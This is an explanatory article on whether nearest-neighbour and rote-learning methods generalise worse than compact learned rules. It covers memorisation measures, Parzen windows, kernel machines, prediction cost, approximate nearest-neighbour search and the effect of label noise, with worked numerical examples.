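# Rote learning and compact models: when nearest-neighbour methods generalise poorly, and what Occam's razor explains

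## Storing examples and learning a rule

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs that improve at a task through examples. In supervised learning, its most common form, each example pairs an input, such as an email, with a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". The program must then label inputs that were not among the examples.

A program that learns from examples can store them and answer each new question by looking up the most similar ones, or it can derive a short rule from them and discard the examples. Many people think the short rule will predict better, for two reasons. Nearest-neighbour methods, the standard way of looking up similar examples, supposedly do badly on new inputs, and according to Occam's razor, the simpler of two adequate explanations deserves more trust. The evidence on these claims, from both theorems and experiments, is mixed.

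The contrast between storing examples and learning a rule is about as old as machine learning. Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described two ways for an IBM computer to improve at checkers. In one, which Samuel called rote learning, the program saved the board positions it met, along with their computed scores, and reused the scores when the same positions came up again. The program eventually saved more than 53,000 positions on tape. It played a very good opening and recognised most winning and losing endings many moves ahead, but its middle game had not improved much. From how often the program used its saved positions, Samuel estimated that a better middle game would need a library at least twenty times larger.

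The alternative was to "save only the generalizations". The program chose 16 terms from a list of 38 for its scoring formula and adjusted their weights as it played. Samuel's stated reason for this was to save storage. The claim that a short formula also judges unfamiliar positions better than a large library is separate and harder to establish.

### The setting

von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, lay out the standard framework. There is a source, which is a fixed but unknown probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. The source produces a training sample of *n* pairs, each independently of the others. The learner turns the sample into a way of labelling inputs, and then faces fresh pairs from the same source. The framework puts no limit on what the source looks like. It does insist that the source stays the same and that the draws are independent,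 which is not always true: in drug discovery, chemists choose which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds are no random sample of anything.

An input does not always determine its label. People who sort emails by hand make mistakes, so some labels in the sample are wrong, which is called label noise. Classes can also overlap. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, anyone guessing sex from that height alone will be wrong at least 40% of the time on average. The best possible predictor gives every input its most probable label, and its error rate, called the Bayes error, is the lowest any learner can reach. No learner can look this predictor up, because the distribution that produced the data is unknown.

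Training error is the share of the sample that a model gets wrong. It can differ greatly from the error on new inputs, which is what people care about. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of measurements that lie almost on a straight line. A complicated curve can pass through every point and have no training error, while the line misses most points by a little. If the true relationship is the line and the small misses are measurement error, the curve will do much worse on the next measurement, a problem called overfitting.

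Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use "generalisation" for the size of the gap between training error and error on new inputs, so a model with a small gap generalises well even if both errors are large. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that a classifier chosen before anyone sees the data generalises perfectly in this sense but is useless. The more practical meaning is accuracy on new inputs from the same source, which is presumably what people have in mind when they complain that a method generalises poorly.

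### An example with eleven questions

Each input is a completed questionnaire with eleven yes/no questions, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible inputs. The source picks 1,024 forms at random, independently and with equal probability, and labels each according to a hidden rule. Some forms turn up more than once and many never do. The chance that a given form never turns up is (1 − 1/2048)¹⁰²⁴, or about 0.61, so the sample covers about 806 different forms, 39% of the total, and misses about 1,242.

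The hidden rule could be majority, where the label is yes if at least six of the eleven answers are yes, or parity, where the label is yes if the number of yes answers is even. Each rule can be written in one line. Each also gives the label yes to exactly half of the 2,048 possible forms, so always guessing yes is right half the time. There is no label noise and the Bayes error is zero, so any mistake on a new form comes from the learner.

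### Lazy learners, eager learners and compact models

A lazy learner stores the training examples and waits until run time to learn from them, while an eager learner builds its model beforehand. Cunningham and Delany (2020) explain in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* that "lazy" refers to this delay. *k*-NN labels a new input by a vote among the *k* closest stored examples, and they note that it is also called memory-based or example-based classification. According to *Naive Bayes and Text Classification I* (2014), an eager learner spends most of its computation on building the model, then classifies quickly and no longer needs the training data. A lazy learner trains quickly but classifies slowly and has to keep all the training data.

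A compact model is a rule whose description is much shorter than the training data it accounts for. In the questionnaire, each stored form takes twelve bits, eleven for the answers and one for the label, so 806 forms take about 9,700 bits. The sentence "at least six answers are yes" has 28 characters, or 224 bits at eight bits a character. (Measuring such lengths fairly is difficult, since they depend on the code.) A large model can still be compact if its training data is much larger. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, cite a language model with 8 billion parameters that takes up around 32 gigabytes, while its training text takes up around 7 terabytes, over two hundred times as much.

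Eager learners are often far from compact. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) points out that modern neural networks can have many more adjustable parameters than training examples. The same training procedures that work on real data also reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when the labels are completely random. Random labels contain no pattern to find, so a network that fits them must somehow store the labels.

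### What people mean by memorisation

Memorising is a natural word for that, although the network contains no list of examples. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) found that researchers use the word in several distinct ways. Three of these uses matter for comparing stored examples with rules.

In the classical sense, a model memorises if it keeps a lookup table of inputs and labels. Other researchers use the word for interpolation, which means fitting every training example exactly, including noisy ones, by any mechanism. In a third sense, called counterfactual memorisation, a model has memorised a particular example if it gets that example right only because the example was in the training sample.

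Storing the training examples, interpolating them and memorising them counterfactually are different properties, and a learner can have one without another. A nearest-neighbour classifier that takes a vote among the five closest examples stores the whole training set but may not interpolate it, because the other four can outvote an example's own label. A network that fits random labels interpolates without storing a table of examples. A learner that infers the majority rule from the questionnaire data fits all 1,024 examples exactly but has memorised none of them counterfactually, since it would have labelled each one correctly without seeing it in training.

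Feldman gives the counterfactual sense an exact form. For a learner, a sample *S* and the *i*-th example in it:

mem(*i*) = P[correct on example *i* after training on *S*] − P[correct on example *i* after training on *S* without example *i*]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed constant such as 0.5. The average score, over the examples and over the training sets that the source might have produced, equals the expected gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new inputs.

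In the questionnaire example, suppose a learner keeps a lookup table and tosses a coin for any form not in it. About 621 of the 1,024 examples are forms that appear only once, and each of these has a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The rest score zero, because removing one copy leaves another in the table. The average score is about 0.30. A new draw matches a stored form 39% of the time, and the coin gets half of the remaining 61% right, so accuracy on new draws is about 70%. Training accuracy is 100%, so the gap is also about 0.30.

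For real models, the score takes a lot of computation because it requires retraining without the example. Lukasik and colleagues approximated it by training a model on each of 400 random subsets containing 70% of the data, then comparing models trained on an image with models that were not. *TRAP* (2026) notes that a single pair of models trained on random halves of the data already gives an unbiased, though noisy, estimate. The extra computation is worthwhile because a model's ability to produce the right answer is little evidence that it memorised the example. As Morris and colleagues observe, a language model can add two numbers correctly without having been trained on that sum.

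### From the lookup table to the nearest neighbour

A pure lookup table memorises its examples and cannot generalise at all. von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example in which inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from there up. The classifier returns the stored label for any number in its sample and +1 for every other number. Its training error is zero, but a new number almost never matches a stored one, so the classifier answers +1 and is wrong on half of all new inputs. Its error stays at one half however large the sample grows, even though the Bayes error is zero.

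The table's 70% score on the questionnaire beats guessing only because some forms repeat. On the 1,242 unseen forms, the table is at chance. With thirty questions there would be more than a billion possible forms, so the same 1,024 draws would cover about one in a million of them and the advantage would almost entirely disappear.

A cleverer program could not label unseen forms any better from the same table alone. A rule for the questionnaire assigns yes or no to each of the 2,048 forms, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible rules. The sample fixes the labels of 806 forms, which leaves 2¹²⁴² rules that agree with every example. For any unseen form, exactly half of these rules assign yes and half assign no.

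To do better than chance, a learner has to prefer some of the rules that fit the examples to others, and whatever makes it do so is its inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Riddle's (1999) lecture notes order learning methods by the strength of their bias and list the rote learner as having none. The rote learner's default answer of +1 is arguably a bias too, but it does not depend on the examples.

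The nearest-neighbour rule is the smallest extension of the table. A table returns a label only when a stored input matches the new one exactly, whereas the nearest-neighbour rule returns the label of the closest stored example, however far away it is. It needs the same storage and still fits every example in the questionnaire sample, but it also gives an answer based on the data for all 2,048 forms.

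A nearest-neighbour method needs a way to measure the distance between inputs, and it assumes that inputs close to each other usually have the same label. For forms with yes/no answers, the basic distance that Cunningham and Delany give is the number of questions on which two forms disagree. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf phrase the assumption as assigning "similar output to similar inputs", and add that if no assumption of this kind holds, learning becomes very difficult or even impossible.

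A nearest-neighbour method's bias comes entirely from its distance function. If the distance were 0 between identical forms and 1 otherwise, every stored example would be equally far from an unseen form, and the method would reduce to a lookup table. Counting the answers on which two forms differ is much more informative, but it does not suit every hidden rule. Changing one answer usually leaves the majority label unchanged but always flips the parity label, so the method does far better on majority than on parity, although the two rules are equally short.

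## How nearest neighbours and Parzen windows predict, and what a prediction costs

Nearest-neighbour rules and Parzen windows predict from the stored examples near a new input. Statisticians call such methods nonparametric because the prediction rule can become more complicated as data accumulate. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996), trace nonparametric estimation to the 1950s and 1960s. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges proposed *k*-NN in 1951. Murray Rosenblatt in 1956 and Emanuel Parzen in 1962 developed the Parzen–Rosenblatt window estimate, and in 1964 Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently adapted it to predict labels.

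Five examples are enough to work through all of these by hand. Suppose a teacher knows how long each of five students studied for an exam and whether they passed:

| Hours studied | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Longer study seems to help, and the student who passed after two hours was perhaps lucky. A sixth student has studied for 2.25 hours, and the teacher wants to predict the result.

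### Nearest neighbours

Write *x*ᵢ for the input of the *i*-th stored example and *y*ᵢ for its label, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Sort the examples by their distance from the new input *x*, so that *y*₍₁₎ is the label of the closest, *y*₍₂₎ the label of the next, and so on. The 1-NN rule is:

prediction(*x*) = *y*₍₁₎

The *k*-NN rule computes the share of passes among the *k* closest examples and predicts a pass if that share is above one half:

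share(*x*) = (*y*₍₁₎ + *y*₍₂₎ + … + *y*₍ₖ₎) / *k*

The new student is 0.25 hours from the example at 2, 0.75 from the one at 3, 1.25 from the one at 1, 3.75 from the one at 6 and 4.75 from the one at 7. With *k* = 1, the rule copies the result of the lucky student at 2 and predicts a pass. With *k* = 3, the vote is one pass to two fails, so the rule predicts a fail. With *k* = 5, all five examples vote, and the rule predicts a pass by three to two. Because *k* = *n* here, it would predict a pass for any new student, even one who had not studied at all.

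When each input consists of *d* numbers, the usual distance is the Euclidean one, which is the square root of the sum of the *d* squared differences. This distance depends on the units. If the teacher also recorded last year's mark out of 100, differences in marks would outweigh differences in hours unless the teacher rescaled one of them.

### Parzen windows

The Rosenblatt–Parzen estimate answers a different question: how common are inputs like this one? It places a bump on every stored example and adds up the bumps:

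density(*x*) = (1 / (*n h*ᵈ)) × Σᵢ K((*x* − *x*ᵢ) / *h*)

Here K is the shape of the bump and *h* is the bandwidth. When each input is a single number, a common choice of K is the bell curve K(*u*) = e^(−*u*²/2) / √(2π), which has an area of 1. Dividing by *n h*ᵈ keeps the area of the estimate at 1, as a probability density requires.

For the student at 2.25 hours with *h* = 1, the terms e^(−*u*²/2) for the examples at 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 hours are 0.458, 0.969, 0.755, 0.0009 and 0.00001. Their sum is 2.183, and dividing it by 5 × √(2π) gives a density of 0.174 per hour. At 4.5 hours, in the gap between the two groups, the same calculation gives 0.059.

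The Nadaraya–Watson formula uses the same bumps to predict a label. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of a pass at *x* is the density of passing students at *x* divided by the density of all students at *x*. The Parzen estimate supplies both: for the numerator, add up only the bumps that sit on passes. The constants cancel, which leaves an average of the labels weighted by closeness:

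share(*x*) = Σᵢ K((*x* − *x*ᵢ) / *h*) *y*ᵢ / Σᵢ K((*x* − *x*ᵢ) / *h*)

In the example, the bumps on passes sum to 0.970, and 0.970 / 2.183 = 0.44. That is below one half, so the prediction is a fail, as with *k* = 3.

The division discards the density, so the prediction doesn't show how much data supports it. For a student who had studied for 20 hours, every bump would be tiny, but the one on the example at 7 hours would be by far the largest, so the formula would predict a pass with high confidence.

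### How k corresponds to the bandwidth

If K is a flat window, equal to 1 within distance *h* and 0 beyond it, the Nadaraya–Watson formula becomes a plain average over the examples within distance *h*. *k*-NN also takes a plain average, but it fixes the number of examples instead of the distance, widening or narrowing the window until it holds exactly *k*. At 2.25 hours, a window of radius 1.25 holds three examples and gives the same answer as 3-NN. At 4.5 hours, the same window holds none, so its average is undefined, while 3-NN still averages three examples, the farthest of them 2.5 hours away.

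With a bell-shaped bump every example has some weight, so counting examples takes a little more care. One measure of the effective number of examples is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², where the *w* are the weights. It equals *k* when *k* examples have equal weight and the others have none. For the student at 2.25 hours:

| Setting | Share of passes | Effective number of examples | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
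| *k* = 1 | 1.00 | 1 | pass |
| *h* = 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.0 | pass |
| *k* = 3 | 0.33 | 3 | fail |
| *h* = 1 | 0.44 | 2.8 | fail |
| *k* = 5 | 0.60 | 5 | pass |
| *h* = 10 | 0.59 | 5.0 | pass |

A very narrow bandwidth behaves like 1-NN because the closest example outweighs all the rest. With a very wide one, every example has nearly the same weight, and the prediction approaches the overall pass rate of 0.6. The density estimate is also poor at both extremes. At *h* = 0.25, the estimated density at 4.5 hours is practically zero. At *h* = 10, the estimate is almost flat, with 0.038 at 2.25 hours and 0.039 at 4.5.

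The best setting depends on the data, and people usually choose it by holding out some of the examples and checking which value predicts them best. It also depends on the number of examples. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, explain that the window should narrow as examples accumulate, so that distant examples stop distorting the answer, but slowly enough that the effective number of examples keeps growing, so that chance matters less.

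### Bumps with trained weights

Support vector machines, a popular kind of classifier from the 1990s, also centre bumps on stored examples, and people sometimes lump them together with Parzen windows. They belong to a family called kernel machines, for which Bengio and LeCun give this general formula:

*f*(*x*) = *b* + Σᵢ αᵢ K(*x*, *x*ᵢ)

With labels of +1 and −1, the prediction is the sign of *f*. In a Parzen window, an example's label and its closeness to *x* determine its influence, and there is no training. A kernel machine's training procedure chooses the coefficients αᵢ using all the examples together.

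On the exam data with *h* = 1, the Nadaraya–Watson average at two hours is 0.45, so it predicts a fail even though the stored student passed, but a kernel machine with the same bumps can match all five labels. Setting *b* = 0 and requiring *f* to equal +1 on each pass and −1 on each fail gives five equations for five coefficients. The solution is about −4.0, 5.9, −4.0, 0.7 and 0.6. The large positive coefficient on the lucky student outweighs the negative coefficients on the two neighbours, and at 2.25 hours *f* is about 0.8, so the machine predicts a pass.

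Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the student at two hours was lucky. Common support vector machines let the user cap the size of each coefficient, which limits how far one odd example can pull the answer. Training also sets many of the coefficients to exactly zero, so the machine can drop the corresponding examples and keep only the rest, which are called support vectors. A kernel machine is therefore partly an eager learner, though it still needs some of its training examples to make predictions.

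### Counting the cost of a prediction

A nearest-neighbour program stores *n* examples of *d* numbers each, so it needs memory for *n* × *d* numbers. The simplest way to answer a query is to compute the distance to every stored example. Each distance takes about *d* multiplications, so the query takes about *n* × *d*. Picking out the *k* smallest distances adds comparatively little. Parzen windows need the same memory and about the same amount of computation. Most stored examples contribute almost nothing to a Parzen prediction, but a simple program has to compute every distance to find out which ones matter.

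Doubling the number of stored examples doubles the memory these methods need and the time each prediction takes. A model with a fixed number of parameters takes longer to train on the extra examples, but its prediction time stays the same. If training takes *T* operations and each prediction takes *c*, compared with *nd* for searching the stored examples, the trained model uses fewer operations in total after *T* / (*nd* − *c*) predictions. A program that answers only a few questions about a large and changing collection may never make that many predictions.

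Keeping only some of the examples reduces both the storage and the computation needed for prediction. Language models that look up passages in a stored memory also need space to store those passages.

### Handwritten digits in 1998

Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, measured how much computation and memory many classifiers need to recognise handwritten digits. They compared the classifiers on MNIST, a dataset they assembled from 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, which became a standard test. One classifier was LeNet-5, a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

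Nearest neighbours compared images pixel by pixel. Storing *n* = 60,000 images of *d* = 20 × 20 pixels takes *n* × *d* = 24 million numbers, and each query takes 24 million multiply-add operations. The error was 5.0% on the ordinary images and 2.4% after a program had straightened slanted digits. LeNet-5 had an error of 0.95% on the ordinary images, or 0.8% when the researchers added distorted copies to the training set.

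| Method | Test error | Numbers stored | Multiply-adds per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, straightened images | 8.4% | 4,010 | about 4,000 |
| Nearest neighbours, straightened images | 2.4% | 24 million | 24 million |
| Nearest neighbours, tangent distance | 1.1% | 25 million | 20 million |
| Support vector machine | 1.1% | 14 million | 14 million |
| Fully connected network, two hidden layers | 3.05% | 267,000 | 267,000 |
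| LeNet-5 | 0.95% | 60,000 | 401,000 |

LeNet-5 stored 400 times fewer numbers than nearest neighbours did and used about 60 times less arithmetic per digit. It also made fewer mistakes, but much of the difference in accuracy came from the distance function that nearest neighbours used. Tangent distance, which largely ignores small shifts, rotations and changes of thickness, reduced the error rate of nearest neighbours to 1.1%, but still required nearly as much memory and arithmetic. Le Cun and colleagues noted that a realistic nearest-neighbour system would compare extracted features instead of raw pixels.

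Nearest neighbours needed essentially no training, whereas LeNet-5 took two to three days on a single 200 MHz processor. Training made 20 passes over 60,000 images. If a training step takes about three times as much computation as a prediction, training took roughly 1.4 trillion multiply-adds. Each LeNet-5 prediction takes nearly 24 million fewer multiply-adds than a nearest-neighbour prediction, so the network makes up for its training computation after classifying about 60,000 digits, which a bank reading cheques would do quickly.

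The researchers also replaced the last layer of LeNet-4, a smaller network, with a nearest-neighbour search over the outputs of the earlier layers. The error did not improve, and the number of arithmetic operations rose from 260,000 to about 10 million.

They expected the advantage of networks to grow with the size of the database. For exact search this follows because *n* × *d* grows with the database, while the computation a network needs for a prediction does not have to. Whether it holds in practice depends on whether a program can find the neighbours without looking at every example.

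### Why search trees stop helping

In one dimension, a program can find the nearest example without checking every one. Once a million numbers are sorted, about 20 comparisons will find the closest one to any query. A k-d tree extends the idea to several dimensions. It splits the examples in half according to one coordinate, splits each half according to another, and continues until each box holds only a few examples. To answer a query, the program goes down to the query's own box and finds the closest example there, at some distance *r*. Then it backs up through the tree, skipping any box that lies entirely farther away than *r*, because nothing in it can be closer.

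This rules out almost all the boxes when there are two or three coordinates, but it may rule out none when there are a thousand. For example, if a million points are scattered evenly in a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, halving them until each sits alone takes about 20 splits, so each box restricts at most 20 coordinates. No coordinate can differ by more than 1, so every box lies within √20, or about 4.5, of the query. But the distance to a point depends on all 1,000 coordinates and averages about 13, and even the closest point is about 12 away. Every box is therefore closer than the nearest neighbour, and the program has to open them all.

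Real data are seldom scattered so evenly, so a tree can do better than this. However, Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, found similar crowding in a collection of image descriptors with 256 numbers each. For 92% of queries, the 100 closest items all lay within 1.1 times the distance to the closest one. They also cite lower bounds showing that metric trees, which divide the data by distance to reference points, must examine most of the data in high dimensions.

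Loh and Lee prove a related limit for any data structure that guarantees a level of accuracy on every query. If a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems is true and the dimension grows faster than the logarithm of *n*, then no such structure with a reasonable preparation time can answer queries substantially faster than a full scan in the worst case. Such worst cases may be rare.

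### Buying speed with approximate answers

Most large systems use approximate search. The usual measure of its quality is recall, the share of the true *k* nearest neighbours that the search returns.

Hashing gives each stored vector a short code, chosen so that close vectors often share a code. For example, the program can draw 12 random planes through the origin and record which side of each plane a vector falls on. Two vectors at an angle of θ degrees fall on the same side of a random plane with probability 1 − θ/180. Vectors 20 degrees apart therefore agree on all 12 planes with probability 0.24, and vectors at right angles do so with probability 1/4,096. The program compares the query only with stored vectors that share its code. To miss fewer neighbours, it repeats this with, say, 20 separate sets of planes. It then finds a neighbour 20 degrees from the query 99.6% of the time and examines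 about 0.5% of the vectors at right angles to the query.

That works well when the neighbours are much closer than everything else. If the nearest neighbour is 45 degrees away, the same 20 tables find it only 47% of the time. More tables would help, but they would take more memory and produce more candidates to check.

Graph indexes link each stored vector to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links. The best known is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which has several layers. According to *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026), a query starts at the top layer, moves greedily towards the closest vectors and drops down a layer at a time. The expected number of steps to the bottom layer grows with the logarithm of the number of vectors. In the bottom layer, the search widens and keeps a queue of promising candidates.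 A longer queue finds more of the true neighbours but takes more time. A plain scan was faster for collections of up to a few thousand vectors.

A third approach, clustering, sorts the stored vectors into groups and searches only the groups whose centres are closest to the query.

*VIBE* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 implementations of these ideas and of search trees, on vectors that neural networks had computed from text and images. Graph and clustering methods were much faster than trees and hashing. When the queries came from the same source as the stored vectors, a graph method was fastest on all eleven datasets at 95% average recall. On 769,382 news texts, each represented by 1,024 numbers, the best method answered about 4,000 queries a second on one processor core at 90% recall. An exact scan of those texts takes 788 million multiply-adds per query, so it would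 need over three trillion a second to match that speed.

The measured gain can be much smaller. In a test with a million documents in *As We May Search* (2026), the median query took 41 milliseconds with an exact scan and 11 milliseconds with HNSW, which reduced ranking quality by 2%.

Finding the last few neighbours takes a lot of time. In *SweepANN* (2026), raising the recall of an HNSW index from 93.45% to 99.75% made each query twelve times slower. According to *ANN Search* (2026), researchers judge these indexes almost exclusively by plotting recall against queries per second, and the recall in such plots is usually an average, which can hide bad answers to particular queries. Loh and Lee tuned HNSW indexes to an average recall of 99% and found that between 3.3% and 29.2% of test queries still fell below that level, depending on the dataset. Jääsaari and colleagues found that, on a set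 of scientific abstracts, one of the fastest graph methods averaged at least 90% recall overall but only 81% on the hundred hardest queries.

The drop is worse when queries come from a different source than the stored vectors, as when someone searches images by typing text. Loh and Lee tuned indexes to 0.99 using stored vectors as queries, then tested them on real queries of this kind. At *k* = 100, between 51.4% and 99.6% of the real queries fell below the target.

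A missed neighbour affects a classifier's prediction only if it changes the vote, and the vector that replaces it is usually also close to the query. But Loh and Lee also computed the five most common tags among each query's neighbours, and with indexes tuned to 0.99 average recall, the list differed from the one found by exact search for up to 27% of queries. A majority vote should change less often than a list of five, because it has only one winner.

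Loh and Lee's own method guarantees a limit on the chance of a bad answer for each query. It rotates the vectors at random and stores a code with one bit per coordinate. The program can rule out most vectors after reading a few dozen bytes of this code, and it computes exact distances for the rest. On collections of up to 100 million vectors, it was about 23 times faster than an exhaustive scan for single queries and 26 times faster for batches. Single queries still took 2.5 times as long as with an ordinary HNSW index, which was tuned to 0.99 average recall but has no such guarantee for each query.

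These indexes change how query time grows, but none of them makes nearest neighbours compact. Most keep the full vectors as well as the codes or links, and a graph can take a long time to build. An index also makes a nearest-neighbour method a little less lazy, because the method does some of its work before any query arrives.

### Short and fast are different properties

A smaller model can need more arithmetic to make a prediction. In the 1998 digit results, LeNet-5 was both smaller and faster than nearest neighbours, but compared with the fully connected network, it stored less than a quarter as many numbers and did 50% more arithmetic. A convolutional network is small because it uses each weight many times, and each use requires a multiplication.

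A lookup table is the opposite case. A complete table for the eleven-question form needs 2,048 entries. The eleven answers, read as a binary number, give the address of the right entry, so a single memory access finishes the job. The majority rule is much shorter, but a program has to add up eleven answers to apply it. When a table covers only some of the possible inputs, an ordinary hash table does nearly as well: it computes a storage address from the input, and finding an exact match takes about the same time among a thousand entries as among a billion. (This works because the match must be exact. Nearest neighbours are slow to find because the program does not know where the closest example is.)

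Short programs can also be extremely slow. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible continuation fits on a few pages, but it would never finish choosing its first move. Bengio and LeCun give a less extreme example, the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Computing it directly from the definition takes two nested loops and *N*² multiplications for a signal of *N* samples. The fast Fourier transform is a longer program that gives the same result with ½ *N* log₂ *N* multiplications. For 1,024 samples, the direct method needs about a million multiplications and the fast one needs 5,120, about 200 times fewer.

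Engineers can make predictions faster with better indexes, more hardware or a smaller stored set. A faster index does not affect whether a shorter rule would predict more accurately, because at best the index returns the same neighbours, and so gives the same predictions, in less time.

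## Noise in the stored examples

A nearest-neighbour rule copies labels, including wrong ones. In the exam data, 1-NN predicted a pass for the student at 2.25 hours because the closest stored student had passed by luck. A short calculation gives the error this copying adds for large samples.

### The error of 1-NN in a large sample

For a new input, *p* is the probability of its less likely label, which is also the best possible predictor's chance of a mistake. In the example of guessing sex from a height of 1.70 metres, *p* is 0.4.

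As the sample grows, the closest stored example gets closer and closer to the new input. If label probabilities change gradually between inputs, the neighbour's label follows nearly the same probabilities. The two labels are independent draws, and 1-NN makes a mistake whenever they differ. Either the new input has the unlikely label and the neighbour has the likely one, or the other way round:

P(mistake) = *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

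At 1.70 metres that is 48%, against 40% for the best predictor.

In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart turned this into a bound on the overall error. Write *R*\* for the Bayes error, which is the average of *p* over all inputs. The large-sample error of 1-NN is the average of 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 2*R*\* minus twice the average of *p*². Since the average of a square is at least the square of the average:

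*R*\* ≤ error of 1-NN ≤ 2*R*\*(1 − *R*\*)

The error of 1-NN reaches the upper limit when *p* is the same everywhere. With *p* = 0.1 for all inputs, its error is 18%. If half the inputs have no noise and the other half have *p* = 0.2, the Bayes error is still 10%, but the error of 1-NN falls to 16%. If 80% of inputs have no noise and the labels of the rest are coin tosses, 1-NN does as well as the best predictor, because no predictor can expect to get more than half of the coin tosses right.

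Cover and Hart assumed that the inputs have a probability density and that the density and the label probabilities are continuous almost everywhere. Devroye's *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (1981) gave two proofs that the bound holds for every distribution of inputs and labels, one of them essentially due to Charles Stone.

This is a strong guarantee for a method that has no model and no training. *Fitting Elephants* (Mitra, 2021) gives the example of a sample with 5% of its labels wrong, where 1-NN errs less than 10% of the time in the limit of infinite data. Without noise, its error goes to zero. But the bound describes an infinite sample, so it also limits what 1-NN can do. At *p* = 0.1, the extra 8 percentage points over the Bayes error remain however many examples the program stores.

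The corresponding bound for a finite sample has an additional term for the distance to the neighbour. Cesa-Bianchi (2024), in *Risk Analysis for Nearest-Neighbor*, considers inputs of *d* numbers between −1 and 1, with a label probability that changes by at most *c* per unit of distance. The expected error of 1-NN on *n* examples is then at most

2*R*\* + 4*c*√*d* × *n*^(−1/(*d*+1))

For *d* = 1, *c* = 1 and 10,000 examples, the second term is 0.04. It shrinks much more slowly when *d* is large.

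### Voting

Suppose that every input has one correct label, but 10% of the labels in both the training sample and the test set are flipped at random. The sample is large enough that the *k* nearest neighbours all have the same correct label as the new input. With *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong if at least two of the three labels are flipped, which has probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

With *k* = 5, the vote is wrong only if at least three of the five labels are flipped, which has probability 0.0086. If 10% of the test labels are also flipped, a tenth of correct votes count as mistakes and a tenth of wrong votes count as correct, so the measured error is 0.1 + 0.8 × (the chance of a wrong vote).

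| *k* | Error against the true labels | Error against noisy test labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 10.7% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 10.1% |

The two columns can give very different impressions of the same method. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of 10% on the test where 1-NN has an error of 18%, so the 18% alone can make 1-NN seem to generalise worse than it does. Using five neighbours instead of one removes more than nine tenths of the 8-point excess.

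When the stored examples are noisier, a reliable prediction needs votes from far more neighbours. Among people who are 1.70 metres tall, a single neighbour is a woman 40% of the time. Women are the majority among 5 neighbours 32% of the time, among 25 about 15% of the time, and among 101 about 2% of the time.

Voting also relies on the label flips being independent. If the person sorting emails labels every newsletter as spam, a newsletter's neighbours all have the wrong label, and a larger *k* does not help. *Leveraging Data Symmetries to Select an Optimal Subset of Training Data* (2026) restates a theorem by Bahri and colleagues that includes a related condition. For samples with some corrupted labels, the theorem guarantees that *k*-NN approaches the Bayes error, but only for *k* below a limit proportional to *n* times the *d*-th power of the smallest distance between two corrupted examples.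 The limit therefore falls as the wrong labels get closer together.

### Bias, variance and Stone's theorem

One of the two components of a vote's error is variance, which arises because the stored examples are a random sample. Another sample from the same source would have had different labels, and the vote might have gone the other way. According to Chaudhuri and Dasgupta's *Rates of convergence for nearest neighbor classification*, the share of votes among *k* neighbours has a standard deviation of about 1/√*k*, so halving it takes four times as many neighbours.

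Bias is the error that would remain if chance variation in the stored examples averaged out. It arises because the neighbours are some distance from the new input, where the label probabilities may be different. Suppose 100 examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is yes between 0.4 and 0.6 and no elsewhere, with no noise. About 20 examples are labelled yes. For a new input at 0.5, 5-NN gives the right answer, but 41-NN gives the wrong one, because only 20 of the 41 neighbours are labelled yes. With 10,000 examples, the closest 41 would all lie within about 0.002 of the new input, and 41-NN would be right.

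In 1977, Stone proved that the error of *k*-NN approaches the Bayes error for any source whose inputs are lists of *d* numbers, provided that *k* grows without limit and *k*/*n* shrinks to zero as the number of examples *n* grows. The increasing number of votes removes the variance, and the neighbours' increasing closeness removes the bias. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) uses a stronger form of the result: when there are finitely many labels, the share of neighbours with each label converges to that label's true probability given the input.

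Chaudhuri and Dasgupta extended the theorem to many other kinds of distance and showed that *k*-NN goes wrong mainly on inputs whose label probability is close to one half, within a margin of about 1/√*k* plus a term that grows with *k*/*n*. Away from that boundary, the label probabilities can be very irregular without doing any harm. When inputs are single numbers and the label probability changes at a limited rate, the best *k* grows like *n*^(2/3). Going from a thousand examples to a million therefore multiplies the best *k* by 100 and divides the share of examples that vote by 10.

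Stone's theorem holds for any source, but it gives no rate of convergence. It even covers the parity rule for the eleven-question form, which nearest neighbours handle badly. A large enough sample contains many copies of every form, so all *k* neighbours are copies of the new form, and *k*-NN looks up that form and takes a vote among its stored labels.

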